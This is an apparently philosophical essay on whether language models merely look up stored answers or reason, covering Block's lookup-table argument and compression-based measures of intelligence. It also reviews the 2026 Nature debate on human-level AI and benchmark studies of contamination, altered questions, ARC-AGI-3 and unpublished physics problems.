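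A brain would take much longer. Choi estimates its size at about 10^14 bits, so to match the gate's 0.25 it would have to produce 2.5 × 10^13 bits of speech. At five bits a word and 200 words a minute, that would take nearly 48,000 years nonstop. So the verdict that people know a language depends on what they could say with unlimited time. Block had argued that a behaviourist can't appeal to this sort of idealisation without making claims about the mind's inner organisation, but Choi can, because the measure already uses a fact about the inside of the system.

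The way Choi counts outputs is a bigger problem. The definition of N doesn't require outputs to be correct, and Choi describes a system that generalises but gets things wrong as "poorly calibrated", not unintelligent. By this definition, a program that repeats whatever a user types would count as knowing English. The program needs very little code, and unrelated remarks produce unrelated outputs, so N grows without limit while C stays fixed.

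The obvious fix is to count only correct answers. Choi also appeals to correctness when discussing a source of random outputs, which would otherwise meet the criterion. The scores for addition stay the same, and the echo loses nearly all its credit. But for conversation, someone must now decide which replies are correct. That requires either a judge or the definition of a "sensible" reply that Block doubted anyone could give.

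### What a language model has room to store

We can also use storage capacity to ask whether a language model could be a lookup table. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of symbols. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can reproduce them only by memorising them. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could memorise about 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or 450 gigabytes.

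At five bits a word, a twenty-word reply takes 100 bits, so a table with one reply to each of Block's 10^15 meaningful sentences would need 10^17 bits, about 28,000 times what the model can hold. Even if each reply were only a yes or no, the table would need nearly 300 times the model's capacity. This table covers only the opening remark, and adding a second remark from the same set of sentences would multiply the number of entries by 10^15.

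Neither of the uncertain figures makes much difference. Morris and colleagues studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their rate to a model with a trillion parameters is an extrapolation. But developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and even if all 16 held part of a reply, the table would be about 6,000 times too large. Block's figure of 10^15 is arbitrary, but at 3.6 bits per parameter the table would fit only if there were no more than 36 billion sentences that could open a conversation.

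So a trillion-parameter model that can reply sensibly to most such sentences isn't a full table. It could still contain a partial table of thirty-six billion replies, which is far more than anyone could check, and an examiner who asks common questions might keep asking ones whose replies are in it. The model could hold more than a million and a half answer tables like the one for the 2,500-question exam. If its training text came to ten trillion words, at five bits a word, the text would contain about fourteen times as much information as the model can memorise, so the model could hold several per cent of it word for word, but not all of it.

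The calculation also allows for many shallow rules. If a rule of the kind in Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program took 1,000 bits, the model could store 3.6 billion of them. Each could cover millions of remarks, so the system would be much more compact than a table, but it might still only match key words to phrases. Compression rules out storing every answer separately, but a system can share storage between answers in many ways, some of them crude.

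### Compact systems that are not intelligent

The score favours narrow systems such as the adding program. For sums of two numbers with a million digits each, log₂ N is about 6.6 million, so a program of 1,000 bits scores about 6,600. An hour of continuous talk contains about 60,000 bits, so a brain of 10^14 bits that could produce any such hour would score less than a billionth. Choi accepts that specialised machines have high densities and general ones have low densities, and calls this "the cost of breadth". But then the score can't measure general intelligence by itself. Someone has to choose the range of subjects first, as the designers of a test battery do.

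The score also leaves out running time. A short chess program could examine every possible continuation to the end of the game and pick the best move. It would play perfectly if given enough time, but in practice it would never finish choosing its first move. By this score it still counts as knowing chess, and it does far better than a grandmaster's brain. One standard correction, which the C-test uses, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. This penalty is very small, since a search of 10^120 steps would add only about 400 bits. Aaronson's condition, that both size and running time should grow polynomially, would exclude the program.

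Chess also provides a case in which lookup works, because people have built complete tables for endgames with few pieces. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, think that Searle's argument is irrelevant to Turing's full test but that an equivalent argument applies to an endgame. They connect human thinking with what the AI researcher Donald Michie called the human window, the range of methods that require little enough memory and calculation for a person to use. On this account a mind has to limit both, and the shortest program may need so much calculation that it is as unlike a mind as the longest table.

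### Which description counts

"Description length" can mean the size of what a system stores or the length of the shortest program that would specify it, and the two may be very different. A few lines of code can print the whole table of three-digit sums, so if C meant the shortest description, the table would score about as well as the adding program. The same would be true of the giant table that McDermott's optimiser makes from a model of Aunt Bertha, since the model and the optimiser together are a short description of the table.

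Choi avoids this by counting a table's entries as they stand, so the score depends on how a system stores its information. That seems right if the aim is to distinguish a calculator from a list of results, but the choice must be applied consistently. Choi says that an electronic circuit for adding n-bit numbers computes without knowing, because each extra bit requires more hardware. Yet the circuit can consist of one small unit repeated n times, and if we count the length of that very short description instead, the circuit knows addition too.

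The length of the shortest description also depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for addition, the adding program might take a few bits, and the mathematics allows a language in which one symbol stands for the whole of Block's table. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain that changing from one general-purpose language to another alters the length by at most a constant, whatever is being described. This constant is unimportant for long enough descriptions, but it can outweigh everything else when the program is short or the language is designed to make a particular description short.

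Like Chollet's formula, the measure depends on the shortest description, which nobody can calculate in general. If you find a 1,000-bit program that prints a certain string, you know that the shortest is no longer than that, but there may be no way to prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. Choi faces this problem when deciding whether outputs are independent, and answers that one can still show how the score grows for typical inputs. The problem hardly matters for the narrower task of ruling out a full table, because the size of a system's files is enough to show that it is too small to contain the table.

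### The particle simulator

Block's computer that predicts your typing by tracking every particle in your body raises a different problem. Storing even one bit for each of the nearly 10^28 atoms in a human body would require almost 10^14 times Choi's figure for a brain. But the computer's size stays fixed however long the conversation lasts, so by Choi's criterion it knows whatever you know. If Block is right that it doesn't think, a system can pass every test without storing its answers and still lack intelligence.

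Block admits that he only sketches an argument for this. He imagines a robot that simulates your psychology. Instead of a computer, its head contains a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing how your mind works. When somebody asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the tiny person receives a description of the sound, works out from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it. The tiny person understands neither the question nor the answer, so Block sees no reason to think that a computer doing the same job would have your thoughts.

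The philosopher William Lycan had objected to a similar example, in which an army of people ran the robot. He argued that someone the size of a molecule inside a real brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block agrees that this changes one's intuitions, but replies that a single operator could do the army's work, so nobody could accuse him of overlooking the whole by focusing on its parts. He also grants that such intuitions are too easy to manipulate to settle the question alone.

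Block does offer a reason that doesn't rely on them. He writes in a footnote that we are justified in calling the robot unintelligent because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. This gives a defender of compression a good reply about the particle simulator. When one of your neurons makes another fire, the numbers that represent the first neuron's particles help determine the numbers that represent the second's. If remembering a name leads you to say it, the simulator contains a corresponding sequence. The simulator seems to mirror these relations in great detail, so by Block's standard it may think. Block could answer that relations between stored numbers are not the right kind of causal relation, but that objection would apply to any thinking program, and he allows that some machines could be intelligent.

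The simulator is therefore a much weaker counterexample than the table. It works out each reply after receiving the question, and it can respond to a remark that nobody anticipated. But we might credit it with thought because it reproduces the organisation of something that thinks, which a count of bits doesn't measure, rather than because it is compact.

### Whether compression is a fact about behaviour

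A measure that divides by the size of a system isn't behavioural, because it gives different scores to the adding program and the table, which respond identically to every three-digit sum. Block's psychologism allows this kind of difference, which behaviourism forbids. Dowe and Hajek acknowledged this by calling their proposal "non-behavioural" in the title of the 1998 version of their paper. Defenders of compression have therefore accepted Block's main point and tried to make it more precise. They replace his vague claim that the machine's processing lacks richness with the claim that it has no rule that serves for more than one case.

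Behaviour can still provide evidence of compression, as Shieber showed. Choi suggests a practical test: the examiner picks a problem too large for stored answers and checks whether each step of the working follows from the one before by a short, regular rule. This is easy for long multiplication, because the examiner knows what the steps should be, but harder for an essay or a conversation, where a step can look reasonable without following from any rule the examiner could name.

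An examiner can also ask the developer for the size directly. This requires much less knowledge of a model's internals than an account of its processing would, and the developer could supply the size without releasing the model. But the examiner has to decide what belongs to the system. Choi includes everything that contributes to the output, apart from working space such as a notebook that starts blank. A notebook full of answers is therefore part of the description, and so is a database that the model searches before it replies. For a model connected to the internet, the relevant store is everything it can look up, rather than just the 450 gigabytes that its parameters could memorise.

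## Behaviour as evidence that other knowledge can overturn

People who treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence can revise what they conclude from a model's answers in light of other facts, such as how much the model has stored, who built it and what text it learned from. They don't need a definition of intelligence to do this, just as nobody needs one to conclude that a neighbour is intelligent. The neighbour gives sensible directions and notices when a joke has fallen flat, and the best explanation is that she thinks. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation.

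Moor (1976) proposed the inductive reading of Turing's game in *An analysis of the turing test*. In a later paper he rejected the common view that the test gives an operational definition, which defines a thing by the procedure for detecting it. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects that Turing cared about the nature of intelligence as well as the evidence for it. That may be right about Turing, but it doesn't refute Moor's position. Block's machine can't refute it either, because Moor never said that everything with the right behaviour must think.

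In 1978 the philosopher Douglas Stalker replied to Moor that we already have a better explanation of what a computer does. Its program and hardware together account for every word it prints, so there seems to be nothing left for thought to explain.

This does not follow, because running a program can be a machine's way of doing something. The column-adder adds by running a program, and we can see how from its code. Likewise, a complete physiology of the brain would explain every word a person says without showing that people don't think. Stalker's reply is much stronger when someone can identify the particular program. Anyone who read the two hundred lines of Weizenbaum's "psychiatrist" could explain the whole conversation, and had no reason left to suppose that the program understood its patients. Merely knowing that the machine ran some program would not have overturned the evidence of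 understanding.

### The case made in *Nature*

Half a century later, *Nature* published a much bolder inference from behaviour. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and refine it by considering cases from Einstein to aliens. Their refined definition requires breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It doesn't require perfection, since no human has it.

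Chen and colleagues' evidence comes in three tiers of increasing difficulty, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier, the level of Turing's test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test at the university in 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February 2026 Chen and colleagues judged that the first two tiers had been met, and thought it unfair to insist on the third when so few people would meet it.

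They defend the method by comparing it with how we judge other people's understanding. They write that we rely on conversation and problem-solving, that we don't "peer inside their heads" to check, and that no single test settles the matter. They think we should judge machines the same way.

Of the objections Chen and colleagues discuss, the closest to lookup is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it. If that were so, models should fail on truly new problems. Olympiad problems are written afresh for each competition, so the results in the expert tier count against this prediction. They also count against the idea that models use a plain list of stored answers, though Chen and colleagues do not seem to discuss the lookup table itself.

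Their answer about world models is weaker. Critics say that language models have no inner representation of their surroundings. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. But a table large enough to contain the answers to all such questions would then have a world model. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes what it would be for an AI to have intelligence from how we could find out. Correct answers about what would happen if someone dropped a glass are good evidence of a world model, and Chen and colleagues didn't need to claim that giving such answers is all it takes to have one.

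*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces their conclusion to functionalism. In philosophy, this is usually the view that a mental state such as a belief or a pain is defined by its role in relation to inputs, other mental states and outputs. A functionalist needn't accept the lookup table as intelligent, because it has virtually no other mental states. The remark about world models is closer to behaviourism.

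### Maudlin's fruit

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objected that a large enough lookup table would meet Chen and colleagues' opening definition, so the definition fails. This does little to weaken their case, since they call the definition informal and use it only as a starting point. Maudlin's other argument, about evidence, is better.

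Maudlin says that when we credit other people with intelligence, we have good reason to think they are doing something like what we do ourselves. It matters that their answers came from a human brain, as it would matter if they had a phone. He compares this with telling at a glance that something in a grocery shop grew. A glance would no longer be enough if you knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit and that some of it might be on the shelf. Large teams of engineers built language models, which never grew up or went to school. Maudlin would trust the same behaviour more in a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, so his view is not a prejudice in favour of humans.

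The comparison fits language models well in one respect. Developers train them on human writing and then reward the answers people prefer, so the training aims in large part to produce the signs by which we recognise intelligence in each other. Such signs are weaker evidence of intelligence when somebody has set out to produce them.

The comparison assumes too much in another respect. A synthetic apple would not have grown, even if it tasted right and had fertile seeds, because whether an apple grew depends on its history. But it could be nourishing. If intelligence is more like being nourishing than like having grown, a good enough imitation would have it. Maudlin wants a machine to work in ways "appropriately similar" to ours, while granting that we don't know how we do it. Block would call the Martians intelligent although their psychology differs from ours throughout, so the required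 similarity can't be very close.

Another reader asked whether performance alone could ever be good enough. Maudlin answered that it couldn't, and added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. We know that the table is unintelligent because we know exactly how it works, and nobody knows that much about a language model. Maudlin also says that the table's impossible size is irrelevant. That is true for a definition, but Maudlin's rule for inferences is to take account of all available information, including the fact that no such table could fit inside a model.

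### What token prediction explains

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, and we have no explanation that rivals intelligence. But we know that language models work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens (words or parts of words), and Vannacci considers this enough to explain what they do. To establish AGI, one would need evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

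It is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition, since a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does. The condition would also cast doubt on our own intelligence if neuroscientists ever fully explained how the brain works. Vannacci could reply that humans would remain intelligent whatever we found out, because the concept of intelligence comes from them. But then it would no longer matter that we don't understand our own mechanism, and there would be no reason to contrast the two boxes.

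"Token prediction" also doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to its probabilities for the next token. The term describes the form of the model's output, because the model gives each possible next token a probability and prints one token at a time. It can also refer to the goal of the first long stage of training, in which developers adjust the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in some text. Given the text "34957 plus 70764 equals", a good predictor will give a high probability to the digits of 105721, but it might find the sum in a table or carry from column to column. Training rewards both methods equally, and both are token prediction, so the term gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

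Vannacci concedes that the complexity of these models makes it hard to retrace the steps to an output, but we would need to know those steps. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that calling a model "just" an autocomplete engine or a lookup table suggests that it can only recite and can't cope with anything unfamiliar. Neither limit follows from the training goal, and the post cites evidence that such models can learn general algorithms.

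The phrase is also out of date as a description of training. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* lists what developers have since added. For example, models now practise on many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the lines of reasoning that more reliably reach the right answer. The goal at that stage is no longer to predict what somebody once wrote.

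Even so, knowing how a model learned can help explain what it does. Brian Leiter, the philosopher of law who runs the blog, reports that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Models learn from published opinions, which sometimes omit some of the judges' reasons, such as their views on economic policy. This is a good use of background knowledge, because it helps us predict a particular kind of failure and where to look for it. But the failure doesn't obviously count against a model's intelligence, since, as another commenter pointed out, somebody who has never had access to the judges' real reasons is ignorant of them rather than stupid.

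### What the tests measure

Test scores are a poor way to tell ignorance from inability. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, consider this a stronger argument against defining intelligence by performance than any complaint about particular benchmarks. A system may score low because it lacks an ability or because it never saw the material, and it may score high only because it has seen the material. Outsiders can't correct for this exposure when developers don't release the training text.

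In a later version of the paper they answer Chen and colleagues. A series of tiers can establish general intelligence only if each tier measures what people take it to measure, and they think the tests often don't. Their example is ARC-AGI-2, a version of Chollet's puzzles built to resist memorisation, on which systems that had mastered the first version scored in the low single digits. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal without instructions. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, the score was 99.9 per cent. The low scores they cited are now out of date, but the gap between one model's two scores supports their worry about what a score measures.

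In a letter also published in *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that success on tests, which developers can often game, is a poor guide to flexibility in the real world. Marcus published a longer version with more of the evidence, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In one medical study, models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing. If a model gives the right diagnosis without the scan, then getting it right with the scan is no evidence that it can read scans.

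In another study, people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while models tended to answer confidently. The letter's three authors conclude that agreement in outputs can hide different processes. Yet the researchers, like Shepard and Metzler, found the difference by studying behaviour. They looked at confidence and stated reasons as well as the final rating.

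Their third example is from 1964, when researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons went on to sort pictures they had never seen, but most of us would hesitate to say that they were reasoning. Success on new cases rules out looking up stored answers, but it leaves several other explanations.

Chen and colleagues don't seem to have replied to these critics in print.

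### Comparing the likelihoods

Both sides make claims about what the behaviour shows, and one can check them by asking how probable the behaviour would be under each explanation. This probability is called the likelihood of the explanation. The rule for using it is

odds after the test = odds before the test × ratio of the likelihoods.

Suppose a system answers ten multiple-choice questions, with four options each, and gets them all right. Suppose also that a system that reasons would get each one right with probability 0.9, and so all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Here is how that compares with some rivals:

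| Rival explanation | Its chance of ten right answers | Ratio in favour of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to public questions | 1 | 0.35 |
| Stored answers, but the questions are new and the system has to guess | 0.00000095 | 366,000 |
| Stored answers, with a 1 per cent chance that the new questions leaked | 0.01 | 35 |
| Shallow rules that work for 80 per cent of such questions | 0.11 | 3.2 |

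A perfect score on public questions slightly favours the explanation that the machine stored the answers over the explanation that it reasoned. A perfect score on new questions very strongly favours reasoning, but even a small chance that the questions leaked removes nearly all of that advantage. More questions from the same source wouldn't restore it, because a leak would probably include them too.

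The last row, the pigeons' case, matters most for current models. Ten right answers hardly distinguish reasoning from rules that usually work. An examiner who wants a better ratio has to find questions on which the rules go wrong. If the rules got only 30 per cent of these right, ten correct answers would favour reasoning by about 59,000 to 1. Finding such questions requires some idea of what the rules might be, and neither Chen and colleagues nor their critics in *Nature* say much about that.

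Block's machine would give sensible answers every time, so if a system were such a machine, the likelihood of it giving sensible answers would be as high as possible. But nobody could build one, so the odds before the test are practically zero, and these low odds rule it out as an explanation of any real system.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Those earlier odds should also include what we know about people and machines. Suppose we think beforehand that a student is a million times more likely to work out the answers than to have memorised them, and that a model is a thousand times more likely to have them stored than to work them out. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. After ten right answers to public questions, the odds are still about 350,000 to 1 that the student reasoned and nearly 3,000 to 1 that the model didn't. We can therefore reach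 opposite verdicts on identical answers without being biased.

After ten right answers to new questions, however, the odds for the model become about 366 to 1 in favour of reasoning. So Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in a machine than in a person, but good enough evidence overcomes that disadvantage. Critics who ask for fresher questions apply the same rule to machines and people. The charge of a double standard fits only those who would let no result change their minds about a machine but would be convinced about a person by a short chat.

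Chen and colleagues also complain that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for models. This is true, but we can do so because people's abilities tend to go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI instead to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. If they're right, we can infer little about a model's untested abilities from a good conversation with it, and models need more testing than people do.

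The same consideration weakens a common reason for dismissing models. If a supposed mathematician couldn't count the chairs in a room, we would suspect that someone else had written the proofs. In a strange intelligence, counting and writing proofs may be largely unrelated abilities, so a silly counting mistake is weak evidence that the ability to write proofs is fake.

Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, welcomes the *Nature* article but adds the qualifications "jagged" and "operational". *Turing cycles* (2026) goes further and argues that the question itself is flawed, because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities" and a model may have it in one sense and lack it in another. An examiner who accepts this has to compare the likelihoods separately for each ability, and may find that a model worked out its olympiad proofs but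 recited its chemistry answers from memory.

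## Do current models retrieve answers or work them out?

An examiner who sees only a model's answers can learn something about how it reached them by asking questions for which a memorized answer would be wrong. Suppose the model was trained on a problem that asks how much money a baker takes in if she sells 12 loaves at $3 each. Recalling the answer and multiplying both give $36. If the examiner changes 12 to 13, multiplying gives $39, but a model that relies on recall may still answer $36.

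*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which changes only one number in problems the model has already solved. If the model's wrong answer is $38, it has probably made an arithmetic mistake, but if it is $36, the model has probably recognised the problem and repeated the original answer.

### Altered questions

The best-known test of this sort is GSM-Symbolic (2024). *ReverseMath* (2026) explains that GSM-Symbolic turns word problems into templates so that a program can fill in new numbers and change surface details. *ReverseMath* itself hides one of the numbers, gives the original answer, and has the model find the hidden number. The baker now takes in $36 from loaves at $3 each, and the model has to find how many she sold. Remembering "$36" doesn't help, because the question already contains it.

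Changing the numbers in a problem can make it harder as well as less familiar. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers change the mathematics, so a lower score may come from weak arithmetic rather than failure to recall a memorized answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by leaving the mathematics alone. It uses 677 pairs of problems, each made up of a GSM8K original and an altered version. In 341 pairs only the characters' names change, and in 336 only the way numbers are written, for example "5 dollars" instead of "$5". A "flip" is a case where a model solves the original but fails the altered version.

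A count of flips means little by itself. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of the problems in either version and its mistakes have nothing to do with the wording. By chance, it will solve the original and fail the altered version on about 9 per cent of the pairs, and do the reverse on another 9 per cent. Only an excess of flips over reverse cases suggests that the model did better on the originals because it had seen them.

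*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (November 2025) tested models on mathematical problems with irrelevant sentences added. When the sentences contained no numbers, the models at first did about as well as before. When they contained numbers, every model did much worse, and accuracy fell by up to 51.55 per cent. The models also solved between 20 and 40 per cent of the problems when the question was left out. The paper suggests that they may have been answering from memory, but they may instead have guessed the question. A person told only that a baker had sold 12 loaves at $3 each would probably answer $36 too. The study came out ten months before GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do much better.

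People's reasoning depends on wording too. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People have to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose wrongly. Most choose correctly when each card has a bar customer's drink on one side and age on the other, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be above a certain age, although the logic is the same. This difference is usually taken as a sign that people reason better about familiar things, not that they have stored the answer about beer.

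A model can score lower on altered questions and still be doing a good deal of reasoning. A pure lookup table would do no better than chance once the wording differed from its entries, so models that still solve many of the altered problems must be doing something other than looking up answers. But they may be using rules that work only for the usual kind of problem, such as always multiplying the two numbers in a question about a baker.

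### Public and held-out questions

Contamination can raise a model's scores a good deal, but it doesn't let the model recall every answer. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one version of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 15,000 clean examples. They deliberately contaminated another version by training it on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete tests. The contaminated version averaged 53.3 per cent on those tests, against 42.5 per cent for the clean one. Its score was higher on one mathematics competition, at 40 per cent against 21.7, but the same on another. Even after training on three copies of every question, the model still got nearly half of them wrong. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2 per cent, so a large amount of clean training helped more than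 seeing the tests.

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on a commercial model, but they can compare its scores on public and held-out questions. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each combine several kinds of thinking, reports this comparison for 47 model configurations. The two sets of ability estimates correlate at about 0.97 and typically differ by well under the margin of error. No model did notably better on the public questions than on the held-out ones.

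This is good evidence that no single developer gained much from the public questions, but it may be weaker evidence that developers as a whole gained nothing. If the benchmark's designers estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers, and every model had memorised the public questions equally well, those questions would simply have looked easy.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models do better on the public half. The gaps range from 9.6 percentage points in favour of the public tasks to 0.8 in favour of the private ones. With 500 tasks in each half, chance differences in how the tasks were divided could produce a gap of about six points. Every model took the same tasks, so an easier public half would raise the public scores of nearly all of them. That explains less well why OpenAI's models scored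 an average of 8.4 points higher on the public half, while open-source models scored 3.8 points higher. The benchmark's designers treat the gaps as a reason to keep checking and not as evidence that the public tasks leaked into training data, which seems right with so few models.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that keeping questions secret removes only one cause of inflated scores. An agent with web access may find the answers during the test, even if they were never in its training data.

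### Defining a concept and using it

A model that has only stored what textbooks say about a concept should be able to define it but have trouble using it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked each model for a definition. If the definition was correct, they asked the model to say whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

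The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, and they failed 40 per cent of the tasks that required producing an example and 40 per cent of those that required editing one. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the share of errors, so that guessing, which would get half of the questions right, counts as a rate of 1.

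In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They think exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model may pass a keystone designed for people without understanding the concept.

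The argument is persuasive, but a definition is a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as something a person can answer correctly only if they can use the concept, but that doesn't establish that definitions are keystones. Turing's oral examiner asked follow-up questions because candidates could learn a definition by rote, and many students who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write one in correct iambic pentameter. Some of the tasks also depend on judgement. For example, experts decided which posts from an online forum showed a given psychological bias, and a model might reasonably disagree with them.

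All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. Examiners can still use the method to look for shallow rules that ordinary questions miss. For example, a model that followed a rule like "a sonnet has fourteen lines" would define the term well enough but would also accept fourteen lines of prose as a sonnet.

### Games without instructions

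ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn something new as it plays. It has 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but nobody explains what they do or how to win.

ARC Prize changed the format partly because developers could train models for the older puzzles without seeing the secret ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the games, describes how a model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning. ARC Prize believes this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The puzzles use those colours, but the instructions hadn't mentioned colours or named the test.

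ARC Prize has released a real lookup machine for ARC-AGI-3, a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people had made. It has learned nothing about the games. Official scores therefore come from private games, which are deliberately unlike the public ones. The designers consider two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. This test applies the idea that a short description shared between cases is a sign of a common rule.

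A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who finished the same level. If it takes ten times as many, it earns only 1 per cent for the level, because the formula squares the ratio. The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Scores are now far higher. This table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and from ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra with those that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives for the standard set-up:

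| Model | Standard set-up, % | Highest score, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. With the developer's own adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning. Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to every customer and were not made for this test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference between the two columns is some evidence about how the models reach their answers, because a model that was discovering the rules as it played would need to remember what it had found, while one that had stored the winning moves would have little use for its earlier reasoning.

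The model's notes also suggest that it works answers out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes examples in which the model used its own shorthand to record the positions of objects, what each control did and the order of its next moves.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would. In the data that accompany ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people, all ten players finished one of the public games, but only two of fourteen finished another. Across the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42 per cent, and the private games are harder. A forum user, momom2, complains in *momom2's shortform* that the designers chose their measure to guarantee a high score for people and a low one for machines.

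That is a reasonable complaint about the comparison ARC Prize made at the launch, but it doesn't weaken the newer results, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, so it now learns these games more efficiently than most people do.

Scores rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 in six months, but it is hard to say how much of this came from better general learning. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, as they could with the older puzzles. This wouldn't give a model the solution to a new game, but it might teach it what such games are usually like. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations people face.

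### Answers that nobody had written down

If no one has ever worked out the answer to a question, a model can't have memorised it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, contributed by specialists who could typically solve one of their own in about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from a recent paper and changed some of its conditions. For example, one problem asks for the four-dimensional version of a black hole calculation that a published paper had done for a five-dimensional spacetime. The answers are numbers that nobody could plausibly guess.

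Chandra and colleagues ran five agents once each with web search and once without it:

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Losing web access made little difference, although many of the problems depend on formulas that a person would have to look up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. So the agents retrieved a great deal, but they still had to adapt the formulas and carry out the calculation. The weaker agents sometimes failed to adapt them. On the black hole problem, for example, Gemini and GLM used the formulas for five dimensions unchanged. Opus made a similar mistake on another problem, but only when it had web access. It took its starting data from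 a published paper although the question gave different data.

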